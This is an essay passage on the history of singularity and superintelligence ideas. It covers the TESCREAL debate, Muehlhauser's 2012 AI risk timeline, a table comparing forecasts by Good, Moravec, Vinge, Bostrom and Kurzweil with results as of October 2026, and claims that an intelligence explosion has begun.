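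Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the people the label covers have something in common. Yudkowsky now wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay leads to deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI and don't want to become posthuman.

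Torres also rejects the rescue claim. Moravec wanted intelligent machines partly as insurance against the sun. Torres answers that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" long before the sun becomes a danger "than to save us from it", and proposes slowing or stopping innovation. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today. That is a strong argument against stopping all technology, but it doesn't show whether we should build a superintelligent machine.

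The science journalist Adam Becker attacked the ability assumption in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks most of humanity's worst problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that extra intelligence probably won't solve them. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a hostile review, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković replies that technology in the broad sense includes social solutions. This is true of a treaty, which somebody has to invent, but the parties also have to trust each other enough to sign it, and invention doesn't help much with that. Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding rules to stop companies from building it. These positions need not conflict, since governments sensibly regulate quack cures.

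Ćirković, discussing Moravec's "mind children", argues that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones, since bacteria still flourish billions of years after more complex cells appeared. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2023 that future machines will be "literally our descendants" and that natural selection does not favour fighting one's descendants. But other human species, which lived much as our ancestors did, are all extinct, and Moravec expected machines to compete with us directly. Also, natural selection favours descendants because they carry their parents' genes, which the machines would not.

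### An insider's timeline

In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* on Less Wrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. His timeline begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who wanted people to destroy every machine before machines replaced them. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". Von Neumann, for example, lectured on machines that build other machines in 1949, ten years before Good's first version of the intelligence explosion. He said that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler ones, but that machines above it can build more complex ones, and that this process can become "explosive".

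Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, doubted that the work had been worth the time, since knowing who first had an idea hardly helps anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that history reduces hero worship. He had also thought there was a small chance of finding a good idea that everyone had forgotten, but he admitted that he had found none. (A week later Wei Dai himself put a searchable copy of the Extropians' old emails online.)

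Another commenter complained that Muehlhauser had left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. He could have named Samuel, who told the readers of *Science* in 1960 that machines have no will of their own, and Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in 1990. The timeline also covers little of what these writers hoped for, because Muehlhauser was collecting arguments about AI as a danger. It mentions Good's 1965 paper only in passing and includes Good's sentence about survival only in Lukasiewicz's paraphrase.

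Still, people who skip the history get things wrong. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the warning of extinction to Vinge's short 1983 essay, though Good had written of "the extermination of the human race" in 1959. The history also shows how earlier predicted dates for superintelligence turned out, which anyone deciding how far to trust a new date should know. Neither Muehlhauser nor Wei Dai mentioned this use.

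### The forecasts in October 2026

Vinge was surer that the singularity would happen than of how it would happen. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he wrote in 1983 that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but that this was "not important". Such confidence can be reasonable when there are many past cases to go on. A doctor who has seen many old men die knows that a man of 100 will die within thirty years, even without knowing what will kill him. Nobody has seen a singularity.

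Kurzweil proposed his best-known date, 2045, after his 1999 book, which according to Maisonneuve (2010) did not mention the singularity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives that date and his forecast that people would be able to upload their minds by 2030.

| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1962): ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | Missed |
| Good (1965): the same | Probably by 2000 | Missed |
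| Good (1970): the same | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Moravec (1976): machines match people | Within ten years | Missed |
| Moravec (1988): the same | About 2028 | Open |
| Moravec (1993): first universal robots | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| Moravec (1999): robots match people | About 2040 | Open |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Bostrom (1998): supercomputers match the brain's raw power | 2004–2008 on a low estimate of the brain, 2015–2024 on a high one | Right on both |
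| Kurzweil (1999): a $1,000 computer does so | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: mind uploading | 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

The forecasts of raw computing power did better than the forecasts of machine intelligence. Supercomputers passed Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, and his high one, 10¹⁷ operations a second, in 2018. Kurzweil was right that computers would keep improving but wrong about the pace. He estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but a $1,000 graphics card in 2019 performed roughly 10¹³, about 2,000 times too few to match it. He had assumed that the computing power a given sum could buy would double every year, which would have meant a 64-fold increase between 2019 and 2025. For ordinary arithmetic, the increase was only about fourfold.

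Uploading is furthest behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram, though not yet a working copy, of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion.

Good and Moravec both pushed their predicted dates further into the future. In 1962 Good predicted the machine in 16 years, and in 1970 he predicted it in 24. Moravec's estimate went from ten years to forty. Vinge avoided this by giving both an earliest and a latest date, so anyone will be able to check by the end of 2030 whether he was right.

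Most of these writers gave no date for the disaster that the machine was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky in effect gave one when he set 2010 as the target for building a superintelligence before nanotechnology destroyed the world. That year passed without a superintelligence or a nanotechnology disaster. If people had known in 2000 that the danger was further off than he thought, they would have had no reason to hurry.

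### Has the explosion begun?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) found "exactly zero instances" of Good's intelligence explosion by November 2025. Two heads of AI companies had already described it as under way. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, a reference to the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in June that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." These statements are weak evidence because both men's companies sell AI. Grba (2026) argues that predictions of superintelligence drive the industry's practices and rhetoric.

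The count of zero in *Humanity in the Age of AI* is also weak evidence. It stops at November 2025, and machines could take over much of the work of designing machines before anyone noticed a change of pace.

If machines do a quarter of a company's research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. If the machines' share were 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Most of the gain therefore comes as the share nears 100 per cent, so a company might notice little until its machines were doing nearly all the research.

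Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has given a much fuller version of the rescue claim than either of them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might do fifty to a hundred years' work in biology and medicine in five to ten years, and so prevent or cure most diseases. He promised relief from humanity's worst problems but did not say that people would die out without the machine. He was also more cautious than Clarke about what a machine could do, since he expected slow experiments, missing data and human institutions to hold back even a very clever one.
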